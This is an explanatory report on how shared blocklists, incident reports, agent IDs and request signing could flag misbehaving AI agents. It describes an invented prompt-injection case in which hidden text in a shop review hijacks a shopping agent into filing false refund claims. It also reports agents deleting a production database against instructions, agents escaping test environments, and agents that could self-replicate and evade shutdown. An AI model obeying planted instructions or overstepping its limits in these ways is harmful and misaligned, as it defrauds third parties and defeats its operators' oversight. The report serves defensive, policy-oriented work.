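# Shared blocklists and incident reports for misbehaving AI agents, and how they fail

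## What is a shared flag on an AI agent, and what is it for?

A shared flag is a report that one organisation sends to others after it has seen a particular AI agent misbehave. The recipients may read it as a warning, or their systems may automatically turn the agent away. A blocklist is a published set of identifiers that other organisations refuse or restrict. Mail administrators have used blocklists against spam since 1997, and security teams trade similar lists of hostile addresses and files. Much less exists for AI agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry and found no standard even for reporting attacks on agents.

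An invented case shows what a flag would be for. A travel company uses an AI agent to buy adapters, luggage tags and amenity kits from online shops. At one shop, a fraudster has hidden an instruction in a customer review, in white letters on a white page, for any AI agent to file a refund claim at every shop it visits, payable to the fraudster. The travel company's agent takes this for a real instruction, files a false claim and moves on to a second shop. An hour later, staff at the first shop notice the claim, trace it to the review and delete the review. This protects later visitors, but the travel company's agent still has the instruction in its memory. It files another false claim at the second shop, where staff don't know about the fraud and pay the refund.

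A flag from the first shop could have prevented that. Security teams have long shared information for the same purpose. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes this sharing as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or websites with little step-by-step instruction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a language model, which does the planning; a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back; and a scaffold, which adds tools and memory. The agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A deployment is one running use of an agent by one organisation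 or person, and the same model may run in many deployments. The operator is whoever runs a deployment and is responsible for it. In the example, the operator is the travel company, not the firm that trained the model.

### Rogue, compromised or misused

The second shop can see only a false refund claim. The claim could have several quite different causes, and the right response depends on the cause.

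A rogue agent acts outside its authorised scope even though no outsider has hijacked it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, records a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 also acted outside their authorised scope. When an agent goes rogue, the fault lies in the agent or its permissions. The operator has to stop it, and anyone running the same model in a similar setup has reason to check their own agent.

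A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an attacker has taken over, as happened to the travel company's agent. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from a software-security project, has separate entries for "agent goal hijack" (first) and "rogue agents" (tenth). Its example of a rogue agent is the Replit deletion. Its example of a hijack is EchoLeak, in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. The operator of a compromised agent is also a victim, and needs a warning more than a ban. The attacker's text needs to be removed wherever it appears.

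Other agents commit fraud because their operators want them to. Repairing such an agent is pointless, and blocking it achieves little if the operator can start another under a new name, so the response has to reach the operator.

A flagging system has to handle failures both with and without an attacker, because agents go wrong often enough in both ways. Of the 487 events that Kumar and colleagues catalogue, 92 are failures with no adversary involved and 110 are attacks or attempted attacks observed in the wild. The rest are mostly researchers' demonstrations and vulnerabilities disclosed before any known harm. The catalogue counts only events that became public, so it cannot give failure rates. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that safety work protects outsiders from the AI system while security work protects the system from outsiders, so a report on a hijacking needs more detail about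 the attacker. If a flag contains only a name and a complaint, the recipient has to guess which kind of failure occurred.

### Seven steps, from sighting to removal

Any system for sharing flags has to do roughly the same work. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues), published by the body that sets internet standards, describes a similar cycle for signs of computer attacks. *HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues), a study of email blocklists, describes a shorter one for spam. For agents, the cycle has seven steps.

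1. Observe. Staff or software at the first shop notice the false claim. They may miss it, or see only half of what happened, because the rest is in the travel company's logs.
2. Report. The shop tells someone outside. It may prefer to keep quiet, since a system that depends on reports exposes the reporters, as *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found in a simulated society of AI agents.
3. Verify. Somebody checks that the report is true. With anonymous reports, Johnson and colleagues warn, the recipient may be unable to tell whether two of them come from independent sources.
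4. List. The list operator, the body that decides what goes on a blocklist and what comes off, writes an entry that names a key, an account, a network address, a model version or an operator. A careless list operator can name the wrong thing, and a dishonest one can condemn the innocent: in the same simulation, a cheating central platform erased its own side's offences and convicted other organisations' agents.
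5. Distribute. The entry goes out to subscribers, the organisations that consult the list and act on it. A compromised registry can silently drop a request to block an agent and return a false acknowledgement, an attack that *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) sets out.
6. Enforce. The second shop's system recognises the agent and refuses or restricts it. It may do so without regard to the reason for the entry, which is how mail servers most often treat email lists according to Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*.
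7. Remove. The travel company clears the agent's memory and the entry comes off. It may come off late: when Li and colleagues deliberately got their own harmless mail servers listed, the entries stood for seven to 30 days.

The faster a list publishes flags, the less time there is to verify them. According to Spamhaus' *Busting Blocklist Myths* (2021), the most widely used email blocklist operator needs less than 20 seconds from detecting a threat to listing it. No person can investigate a report in that time, so any checking has to be automatic. But a slower list would also leave victims, because an agent can visit many shops while someone reads the logs.

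### Lessons, alerts, scores and automatic blocks

Organisations mean different things by "sharing" an incident, and a mistake in what they share costs very different amounts.

The mildest shared flags pass on lessons from past incidents. The Agent Incident Registry, for example, keeps a source and a supporting quotation for each event, so that people who design safety tests can see which kinds of failure their tests leave out. If a record is wrong, someone builds a test around an event that didn't happen quite that way. Alerts are more urgent, and Johnson and colleagues define security alerts as brief notices, usually written for people to read, about current weaknesses and attacks. If the second shop had received an alert about refund fraud by hijacked agents, a clerk might have held the claim and phoned the travel company, which would have wasted an hour if the alert was false.

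A score is a number or grade that the recipient's software weighs with other evidence. Levine explains that some spam filters use blocklists this way, so a listing adds to a message's total but doesn't decide the outcome alone. An error in a score can change the result in borderline cases. With automatic blocking, the subscriber's machine refuses the agent outright, with no person involved. One wrong entry then shuts the travel company out of every subscribing shop at once, and the company may find out only when its orders fail.

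So an error does more harm the closer a system comes to automatic blocking, partly because the penalty is harsher and partly because fewer people are left who might doubt the entry. The benefit also grows. A block would have saved the second shop the refund, while a lesson catalogued months later would have come too late to help it.

The list operator does not fully control how subscribers use its data. Paine and colleagues note that a defender who receives a sign of an attack, with enough context, can choose to log it, monitor it or block it. They advise defenders to consider how much they trust each source before letting software act on its data without human review. An entry meant as a caution can therefore become a ban if a subscriber has set its software to block whatever is listed.

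### How an email blocklist works

Most of the evidence on automatic blocking comes from email. In 1997 the software engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began keeping a list of network addresses that had sent them spam. They first distributed it as a feed for routers, which cut off all traffic from a listed address. Many network managers wanted to block only mail and were not prepared to use a router feed, so Rand and Vixie put the list into the domain name system, which translates internet names into numeric addresses. That version soon became more widely used than the router feed.

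Levine documents how a mail server checks a sender against a shared list. Suppose a mail server at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, and the receiving server subscribes to a list at bad.example.com. The receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers in the sender's address, appends the list's domain, and looks up the address of 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com in the domain name system. If the list contains the sender, the lookup returns an address, by convention 127.0.0.2, from a range that computers use to refer to themselves. The receiving server treats any such answer as "listed". If the list does not contain the sender, the lookup finds no such name, and the message goes through unless another check stops it.

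An entry can also include a line of text giving the reason, which the receiving server often passes back to the sender in its refusal. Different answers can indicate different reasons: on Spamhaus' combined list, 127.0.0.2 marks a source of spam and 127.0.0.4 a machine infected with malware. Each answer has a lifetime, after which the subscriber must discard it and ask again. Levine suggests this might be days for a list of home-user addresses, which changes slowly, and minutes for a list of addresses seen sending spam. Every list of ordinary (IPv4) addresses must contain 127.0.0.2 as a test entry and must not contain 127.0.0.1, so subscribers can tell a working list from a broken one that returns "listed" for every address.

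The method uses few resources, and mail servers use it widely. Li and colleagues analysed 190 million bounce messages that a large Chinese email provider received over 15 months, and found 307,244 domains whose servers named a blocklist when refusing mail. That is a lower bound, since some servers refuse mail without naming the list. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail, 53 used blocklists, and all 53 used Spamhaus. About 95% of the domains in the study relied on a single list. A decision by one list operator thus takes effect at hundreds of thousands of organisations that had no part in it. Levine writes that a subscriber is "entrusting part of his or her server management" to whoever runs the list.

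### Indicators and feeds

Security teams also share a looser kind of information called indicators, which are observable signs of an attack. An indicator might be the address of a server that sends commands to infected machines, a suspicious domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A threat-intelligence feed is a regularly updated supply of indicators, usually in a standard format that security software can read automatically. Companies, industry groups, researchers and governments all publish them. Paine and colleagues give the example of APT33, a hacking group that the industry considers state-sponsored. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and industry partners circulated nine hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names, a set small enough for a firm with no analysts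 to use. More precise indicators tend to go out of date sooner. A hash matches one file and practically nothing else, but an attacker can change the hash by recompiling the program. A description of the attacker's habits stays useful longer but also matches more innocent behaviour. Network addresses have become less precise because cloud providers reassign them and many users may share one.

### Where agents differ from mail servers

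Email blocklists already handle one problem that agents also raise, which is that a misbehaving machine can have an innocent owner. Levine describes separate sublists for computers taken over by malware. Spamhaus keeps hacked but legitimate resources in their own section, which subscribers can ignore or act on, though acting on it carries a higher risk of false alarms. A list of agents could mark compromised ones in the same way, but the comparison with email is weaker beyond that.

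Blocking a mail server's address stops its mail until the owner moves the server to another address. An AI agent's operator, however, can run ten thousand copies of it, each under a different account. Listing one copy on a blocklist doesn't stop the others, and listing the model they share also blocks everyone else who uses it. Reid and colleagues consider the more extreme risk of agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, which they place at the edge of what a deploying organisation can control.

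Agents also change while keeping the same name. An operator can swap the model, rewrite the instructions or clear the memory in an afternoon, and the changed agent may be harmless or worse than before. Operators do this as routine maintenance, without considering any blocklist, unlike attackers who alter a file so that it no longer matches a flagged hash.

The most important difference is that text written by other people can make an agent misbehave. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that agents combine tools, other agents and outside data as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave well. The travel company's agent could have bought from two hundred shops without trouble before it read that one review. The same review would also make other companies' agents misbehave, and none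 of them are on any list. A flag on the travel company's agent stops only that agent, whereas an indicator for the hidden text would protect more shops and operators until the fraudster rewords it.

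## What has been proposed or built for AI agents?

No shared blocklist of AI agents is in wide use. Most schemes that companies, researchers and governments have put forward since 2025 pass on lessons from past incidents or send alerts for people to read. Two schemes use scores for agents. One small open project offers automatic blocking, but its list was empty at launch.

Several of the proposals followed the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported such escapes. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of them.

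### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in late July 2026. On 4 August, members published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. The drafters came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

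SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, tell affected organisations, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's purpose as shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. It is not a blocklist, so a company could report its own agent without putting it on a list for others to refuse.

Three kinds of event would be reportable, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

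- an AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system goes on probing a live target after its operator has come to suspect that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the system was believed to be in a simulation. The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Without that clause, a developer could have argued that most of the summer's escapes were tests gone wrong and did not need to be reported.

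These categories fit break-ins better than other misconduct. The travel company's agent in the earlier example filed a false refund claim, presumably through a form any customer could use. It did not enter a system without permission or expose a secret. Going by Axios' summary, the travel company might have nothing to report, even though the second shop lost money.

Members would have to keep the evidence from an incident, including prompts, tool calls, identities, permissions, credentials and traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did. These records may be SAFE's greatest advantage over a flag from an outsider. The travel company's trace would show its agent reading the fraudster's review at the first shop and then filing the claim, so an investigator could tell that somebody had hijacked it. The records may also contain customers' details and working passwords, so a company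 has good reason to be careful about who reads them.

Axios and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive between them give five deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
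| 90 days | Report on what it has done to fix the problem |

The 30-day report is the loosest of these requirements, because a member could withhold it for security, legal or investigative reasons. The four-day deadline is reasonable for an investigation but slow for a warning. If an incident happens on a Friday, the first report is due the following Thursday, while the travel company's agent reached its second shop within the hour. Even the duty to notify affected organisations at once might not have helped, since the second shop was not affected until the agent arrived there. Shops could learn from SAFE to screen their reviews for hidden instructions, which would protect them from the next fraudster.

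#### The comparison with aviation

The drafters took their model from aviation. The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's harness is like a flight recorder because it can record everything the agent does. He argued that if security experts could read its records after an accident, they could choose better controls for the whole industry.

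The comparison combines two parts of aviation safety that work differently. NASA's system relies on voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and others, usually about events that fell short of an accident. Accident investigators use flight recorders, which they have legal powers to obtain. SAFE would depend on its members for both the frankness of a voluntary report and the detail of a flight recorder.

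Pilots also benefit from reporting, because the US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA promptly. SAFE has no formal safe harbour to shield companies from legal consequences for what they disclose. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice president, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the draft, and companies that liked the proposal in August may change their minds when their lawyers see the first report.

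#### Who is missing

Axios counts more than 120 member organisations in the alliance. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members at the launch, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined when the draft appeared a week later. Agents from all three companies were involved in the summer's escapes. Non-members would not have to submit reports to SAFE. Hugging Face could describe what OpenAI's agents did to its servers, but OpenAI would hold the prompts and traces that explain why.

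The drafters invite developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, with government agencies as observers that have no control. The Linux Foundation adds that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and that the same process should apply to open and proprietary systems. That neutrality would matter more if SAFE's findings began to affect who can do business with whom.

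#### Rules that software could apply

Such effects are possible because SAFE might publish more than advice. The Linux Foundation mentions reusable tests, detection rules, reference configurations and machine-readable policies, which software could apply without a person reading them. For the refund fraud, a detection rule might look for white text addressed to AI agents on a white page. A policy might stop any agent from claiming a refund payable to someone other than the buyer.

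Neither rule would name an agent, so both would work no matter which company's agent the trick hijacked. But they could still stop innocent agents. For example, a person who buys a present may legitimately want the refund to go to the friend who received it, and an agent acting for that person would break the policy. So SAFE could cause some of the same errors as automatic blocking, even without keeping a blocklist.

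By early September the Open Secure AI Alliance had become a Linux Foundation project. Its website, titled *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. When published, the draft had no launch date and no way to file a report.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry already has 487 records because Kumar and colleagues gathered public events instead of waiting for companies to report. They quarantine leads that don't have a source and a supporting quotation.

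This evidence rule keeps rumours out of the count and lets a reader check each record against its source, but the source may still be wrong. A quotation from a news story about a deleted database shows only that somebody reported the deletion, and the operator's logs might contradict the report. Such a record is tolerable in a catalogue of lessons but would be a poor basis for refusing a company's agent.

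The registry cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because public reports don't give the total number of failures or the number of occasions on which an agent could have failed. Suppose one agent has 1,000 deployments and five publicised failures, while another has ten deployments and one publicised failure. The first has five times as many entries, but its failure rate is 0.5%, compared with 10% for the second. A company that admits its failures will also have more records than one that hides them. A ranking based on the registry would therefore penalise popular agents and honest operators.

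### Government guidance and its critics

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which advises developers on what to do when their own agents get out of control. Its ten voluntary practices range from technical controls to public disclosure. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They call these systems "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's new term for advanced AI.

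Their central term is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A footnote explains that actions count as instructed if the agent is following instructions planted by an attacker. The definition therefore covers rogue agents but not compromised ones, such as the travel company's agent, which followed the instructions in the fraudster's review.

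The NSA's (2026) press release announcing the same document describes control incidents differently, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". The false refund claim fits that description, since the travel company never wanted it. The document itself also counts incidents that affect no one outside the organisation. If one company relied on the press release and another on the document, they would count different events, and pooling their reports would mix the two.

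In another respect the agencies' definition is wider than SAFE's categories, because NIST, NSA and CISA include incidents outside computer security, such as unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outsiders. If the travel company's agent had invented the refund fraud by itself, the agencies would treat it as a control incident, provided it was significant enough. A hijacked agent that broke into a server would be reportable under SAFE but outside the agencies' definition.

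The practices include blocking, but operators would apply it to their own agents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators limit an agent's network access, to a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and build ways to block or terminate its activity quickly. An operator can stop every copy of its agent at once, which a shop's blocklist cannot do.

The operator has to learn of the problem first, so the agencies tell organisations to create channels for affected third parties to report incidents. Three later practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and making public disclosures.

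The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) charges that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies' document partly supports this complaint. It is written mainly for the organisations whose agents cause the trouble, and because its practices are voluntary, a victim cannot insist on an answer. But the agencies do ask developers to listen to victims and coordinate with them. A harder, practical problem is that a shop that finds a false claim may not know whose agent filed it, and therefore which reporting channel to use.

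#### Finding somewhere to report

Even people who know which developer is responsible have trouble reporting a flaw. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* introduces FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, and describes problems with earlier channels. Experienced researchers often did not know where to send a report, and developers kept several inboxes for different kinds of flaw. Recipients asked for different information, classified harms in incompatible ways and had different rules about what they could share.

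As a result, the reporter has to notify each developer separately. MIT points out that a report to one developer doesn't speed up a report to another. Suppose the fraudster's review can hijack agents built on five companies' models. The first shop would have to find five reporting channels and fill in five forms, with no commercial reason to do so after deleting the review from its own site.

A distinction from a US government workshop in May 2026 helps explain why these channels are not connected. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated public authority, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A developer can report every incident as required without other companies learning anything. SAFE would combine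 elements of both, with formal deadlines but a private body receiving the reports.

The large developers exchange some information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Online shops are not members, so they would hear of a danger only if a member chose to tell them.

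### Alerts, and a centre to send them

Government alerts already cover attacks that use agents. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were using agents to automate parts of their break-ins. It named five software frameworks, including PentAGI and HexStrike, and reported numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

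CISA's alert said that agents had made attacks faster and more numerous, but did not suggest that the methods were new. It advised recipients to take systems off the public internet where possible, install security updates promptly and use login methods that resist phishing. Recipients can follow this advice without having to identify any agents. If the alert exaggerated the danger, they will only have installed updates earlier than necessary.

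In July 2025, the White House proposed a permanent body for such warnings, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), in *America's AI Action Plan*. Banks and other industries have long had similar centres, through which members pool information about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC, which would share information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure sectors.

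The centre is still a proposal. The same plan prompted the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. The resulting report, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November, left incident information sharing as an area for future work. It also left open how to divide responsibilities between the companies that develop models, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them. An AI-ISAC would need to know this before it could decide whom to contact about the travel company's agent.

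### Agents as reporters

People will miss many incidents between agents, which can happen quickly and when nobody is watching. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting systems that would accept reports from agents as well as people. In the refund case, an agent handling claims for the second shop might notice that the payee was not the buyer and file a report within seconds.

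Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that the large developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. The volume of data was too great for people to read. The US agencies cautioned against relying on AI monitors alone, and this caution applies even more to reports sent outside the company. A mistake that may only waste some of an employee's time inside a company could affect every subscriber if the monitor can report to a shared list.

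Agents can also file reports for bad reasons. The review that made the travel company's agent claim a refund could just as easily have made it accuse a competitor's agent of fraud. An agent's report therefore needs to include evidence, such as the disputed claim and the time it arrived, so that a recipient does not have to take the agent's word.

### Scores for agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public records about agents on Ethereum, a shared ledger that no single company controls. It has run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing the agent. A reputation registry stores others' ratings of the agent under that number.

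Any account can rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and anyone the owner has authorised to manage it. A rating consists of a whole number and a number of decimal places, so 9977 with two decimal places means 99.77, which might be the percentage of time the agent was available. The reviewer can add tags and a link to a file with the details. The first shop could rate the travel company's agent at zero, tag the rating "refund fraud" and link to the claim. The travel company could post a reply explaining that a fraudster had hijacked the agent. The shop could later revoke its rating, but the ledger would keep a record of it.

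ERC-8004 has no list operator to decide which ratings are true. Its designers require a reader who wants a summary to name the reviewers whose ratings should count, because one person can open thousands of accounts and praise or condemn an agent from each. This leaves the reader to work out which reviewers are honest. The second shop would have to know in advance that the first shop was, and most small shops know nothing about each other.

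An average of many ratings also changes little when an agent suddenly starts misbehaving. Suppose 200 shops have each rated the travel company's agent at 100, and then the first shop posts its zero. The average falls from 100 to about 99.5. A shop that admits every agent above 95 would still admit this one an hour after the hijacking. The shop's software could give more weight to recent ratings, but then one malicious reviewer could do more damage. ERC-8004 helps here because the zero and its tag are public, so a careful reader can look for them instead of relying on the average.

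AgentReputation, a research proposal for marketplaces where agents take on software work, addresses a different weakness of simple scores. An agent that is good at fixing bugs may be bad at security audits, and passing a quick automatic test means less than passing an expert's review. The proposal would keep separate reputations for different kinds of task and record how strictly the work was checked. A marketplace could then give an agent more access, or require a stricter check, depending on the risk of the job.

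This would make a score more informative, but it is designed mainly to measure competence. The travel company's agent bought luggage tags competently both before and after it read the review, so even a finely divided reputation for buying would not have shown that the agent had also started filing false claims.

### Automatic blocking

Many websites already share the blocking of unwanted bots, mostly through companies that filter their traffic. In August 2025 one of the largest, Cloudflare, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' bans. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disguised traffic. Perplexity denied the accusation and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The two companies could not agree on whose software was responsible, even though copying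 web pages is simpler to judge than the conduct of an agent that buys things and claims refunds.

One small open "abuse database" goes further and invites reports on agents from anyone. According to its launch post, people can report an agent without proving who they are, and software that consults the database can block reported agents automatically. The list was empty at launch, so the project offers no evidence yet on how well shared blocking works for agents. It does show that such a list takes little work to set up. Collecting true reports and checking them takes much more work, and the launch post gives no sign that anyone had begun.

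A working blocklist would also need a dependable name for each agent, which schemes such as Web Bot Auth, a method for agents to sign their web requests, are only beginning to supply. The schemes that exist or have reached a public proposal differ mainly in how much they leave to the recipient's judgement:

| Scheme | What is shared | Who may report | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
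| SAFE (draft) | Confidential incident reports; published lessons and possibly rules for software | Members | The exchange, under independent governance | Members improve their controls |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public events, each with a source and a quotation | Kumar and colleagues compile it from public sources | Kumar and colleagues, by their evidence rule | Researchers design better safety tests |
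| US agencies' practices (voluntary) | Notices to affected parties, government and the public | Developers and operators; outsiders through reporting channels | The developer or operator | The developer or operator contains or stops its own agent |
| CISA's alert | Names of attack frameworks, with defensive advice | CISA | CISA | Recipients strengthen their defences |
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Information about threats to AI security | Probably its members and government | Homeland Security would lead | Recipients choose their response |
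| ERC-8004 | Ratings, tags and replies | Any account not tied to the agent's owner | Each reader, by choosing which reviewers to count | The reader's software weighs the score |
| AgentReputation (proposed) | Reputation by type of task and strictness of checking | Whoever checks the agent's work | The marketplace, by its own policy | The agent gets more access or stricter checks |
| Open abuse database | Reports that name agents | Anyone, without proof of identity | Software, automatically | The subscriber's system blocks the agent |

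## What would an entry on the list name?

An entry has to name something that a subscriber's software can recognise. For AI agents, there are seven main candidates, each with a serious weakness. A website can see some identifiers directly, such as a network address, but an operator can change these for almost nothing. Others, such as the legal name of the company behind an agent, are hard to change but cover many agents that have done nothing wrong.

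Suppose the first shop wants to warn others about the travel company's agent. Its entry could name the network address that sent the false refund claim, or the signing key that the operator's software uses to mark requests as its own. It could name the agent instance (the one running copy, with its own memory), the operator account that the agent used at the shop, or the legal operator, which is the travel company. It could also name the model version behind the agent, or a tool or skill package (a bundle of code and instructions that an agent loads for a particular job).

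| Identifier | How long it lasts | What a replacement costs | Innocent parties who share it | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Minutes to years | Almost nothing at a cloud provider | Often many, such as the provider's other customers | Any website that receives a request |
| Signing key | Until it expires or the operator changes it | Almost nothing, unless websites admit only keys they know | None if one operator holds it; every customer if a platform signs for all of them | Anyone with the public half of the key |
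| Agent instance | One run or conversation, or longer if the agent keeps its memory | Almost nothing | None | The company hosting the agent; others only if that company signs the ID |
| Operator account | Months or years | A new email address, or more if the service checks identity | The operator's other agents, and the real owner if someone stole the account | The service that issued it |
| Legal operator | Years | The price of registering a company, plus the lost reputation | All its other agents, staff and customers | Whoever checks company registers or identity documents |
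| Model version | Until the developer withdraws it | A change of settings, if another model will do | Every other operator of the same model | The company hosting the model; a website usually can't |
| Tool or skill package | Until the next release | A small edit and a new name | Everyone who uses it for honest work | Anyone with a copy, by comparing hashes |

The best choice depends on the cause of the misconduct. If the agent was hijacked, an entry naming that one instance would stop the false claims without blocking the travel company's other agents. If the agent went rogue, the entry may need to name the model or a tool. In a case of deliberate fraud, it may need to name the legal operator. The first shop could not tell which kind of entry it needed until its staff found the review.

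A subscriber also has to recognise the agent when it arrives. Every request comes from some network address, but a website has to rely on the agent's own software for the model's name. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that any attacker can copy text containing an AI system's name. If a list bans one model, a dishonest operator can claim to be using another.

### Agent IDs

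Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an ID that other parties can check. The ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes, which might include a description of the system, safety certificates or a link to past incidents. In the simplest version, the identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance, so a list could name a single instance or every instance of the same system.

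Their example resembles the refund case. An agent begins to malfunction, perhaps because an attacker planted instructions, and disrupts several online services. Without an ID, each service can cancel the access token it issued, but the agent can continue at other services, which issued different tokens. With an ID, all the services can report the same agent to the company hosting it, which can connect the complaints, investigate and shut the agent down.

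How long such an entry stays useful depends on how an instance is defined. Chan and colleagues define it as roughly one user's continuous session with an AI system. If the travel company wiped the agent's memory and started a new session, the new instance would have a new ID, and the old entry would do no further harm. But an operator can copy the old session's text into a new one by hand. The fraudster's instruction would then be in a session whose ID nobody had flagged.

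Choosing what to name is harder still when agents start other agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every copy and every sub-agent its own ID, with a verifiable link to its parent. It describes an online retailer running thousands of shopping assistants, each of which might exist for only a few minutes. An entry naming one assistant would be useless almost at once, while an entry naming the parent would last but also block all the well-behaved assistants.

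An ID also has to resist forgery. Chan and colleagues consider attackers who alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Encryption and digital signatures can protect against these attacks, but they can't make the information in an ID accurate. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published description. Chan and colleagues also warn that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence, because an attacker who misuses an ID can get its owner falsely accused.

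### Binding an agent to a legal person

An ID for an agent instance does not tell the shop whom to contact. For that, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe "identity binding" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company, then ties it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's licence plate, which most people can read but only some can trace to a driver.

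The legal identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers for a criminal investigation. The first shop could send the agent's ID to the intermediary, which could alert the travel company without revealing its name to the shop. That would solve the problem of a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the damage.

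The intermediary would have to do its checks properly, and a business that sells credentials has reason to be lenient. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. TRUSTe often failed to make the checks it advertised, and one study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't. Untrustworthy websites have more to gain from a certificate, so a careless certifier can attract the customers it should refuse.

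### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a practical scheme for recognising agents, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. It works in three steps.

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, which are long numbers that belong together. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. For each request, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The request also includes a line called Signature-Agent, which tells the website where to find the public key.
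3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone who holds the private key could have produced it.

The website's operator can then be confident that two requests came from the same key holder, even if they arrived from different network addresses. But the key doesn't show whether its holder is honest or whether an attacker has hijacked the agent. The travel company's agent, for example, would have signed its false refund claim correctly. A key also doesn't identify a legal person. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes keys, like network addresses, as "a pseudonymous form of identity".

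A small website would not know where to find the keys of thousands of agents, so Cloudflare also proposes a registry format. A registry is a plain text file that lists the web addresses where agents' keys are kept. Anyone can write one and publish it online or email it, and a website can load several at once. Operators themselves fill in a separate "card" for each agent, with details such as their name, a contact address and how often they expect the agent to make requests.

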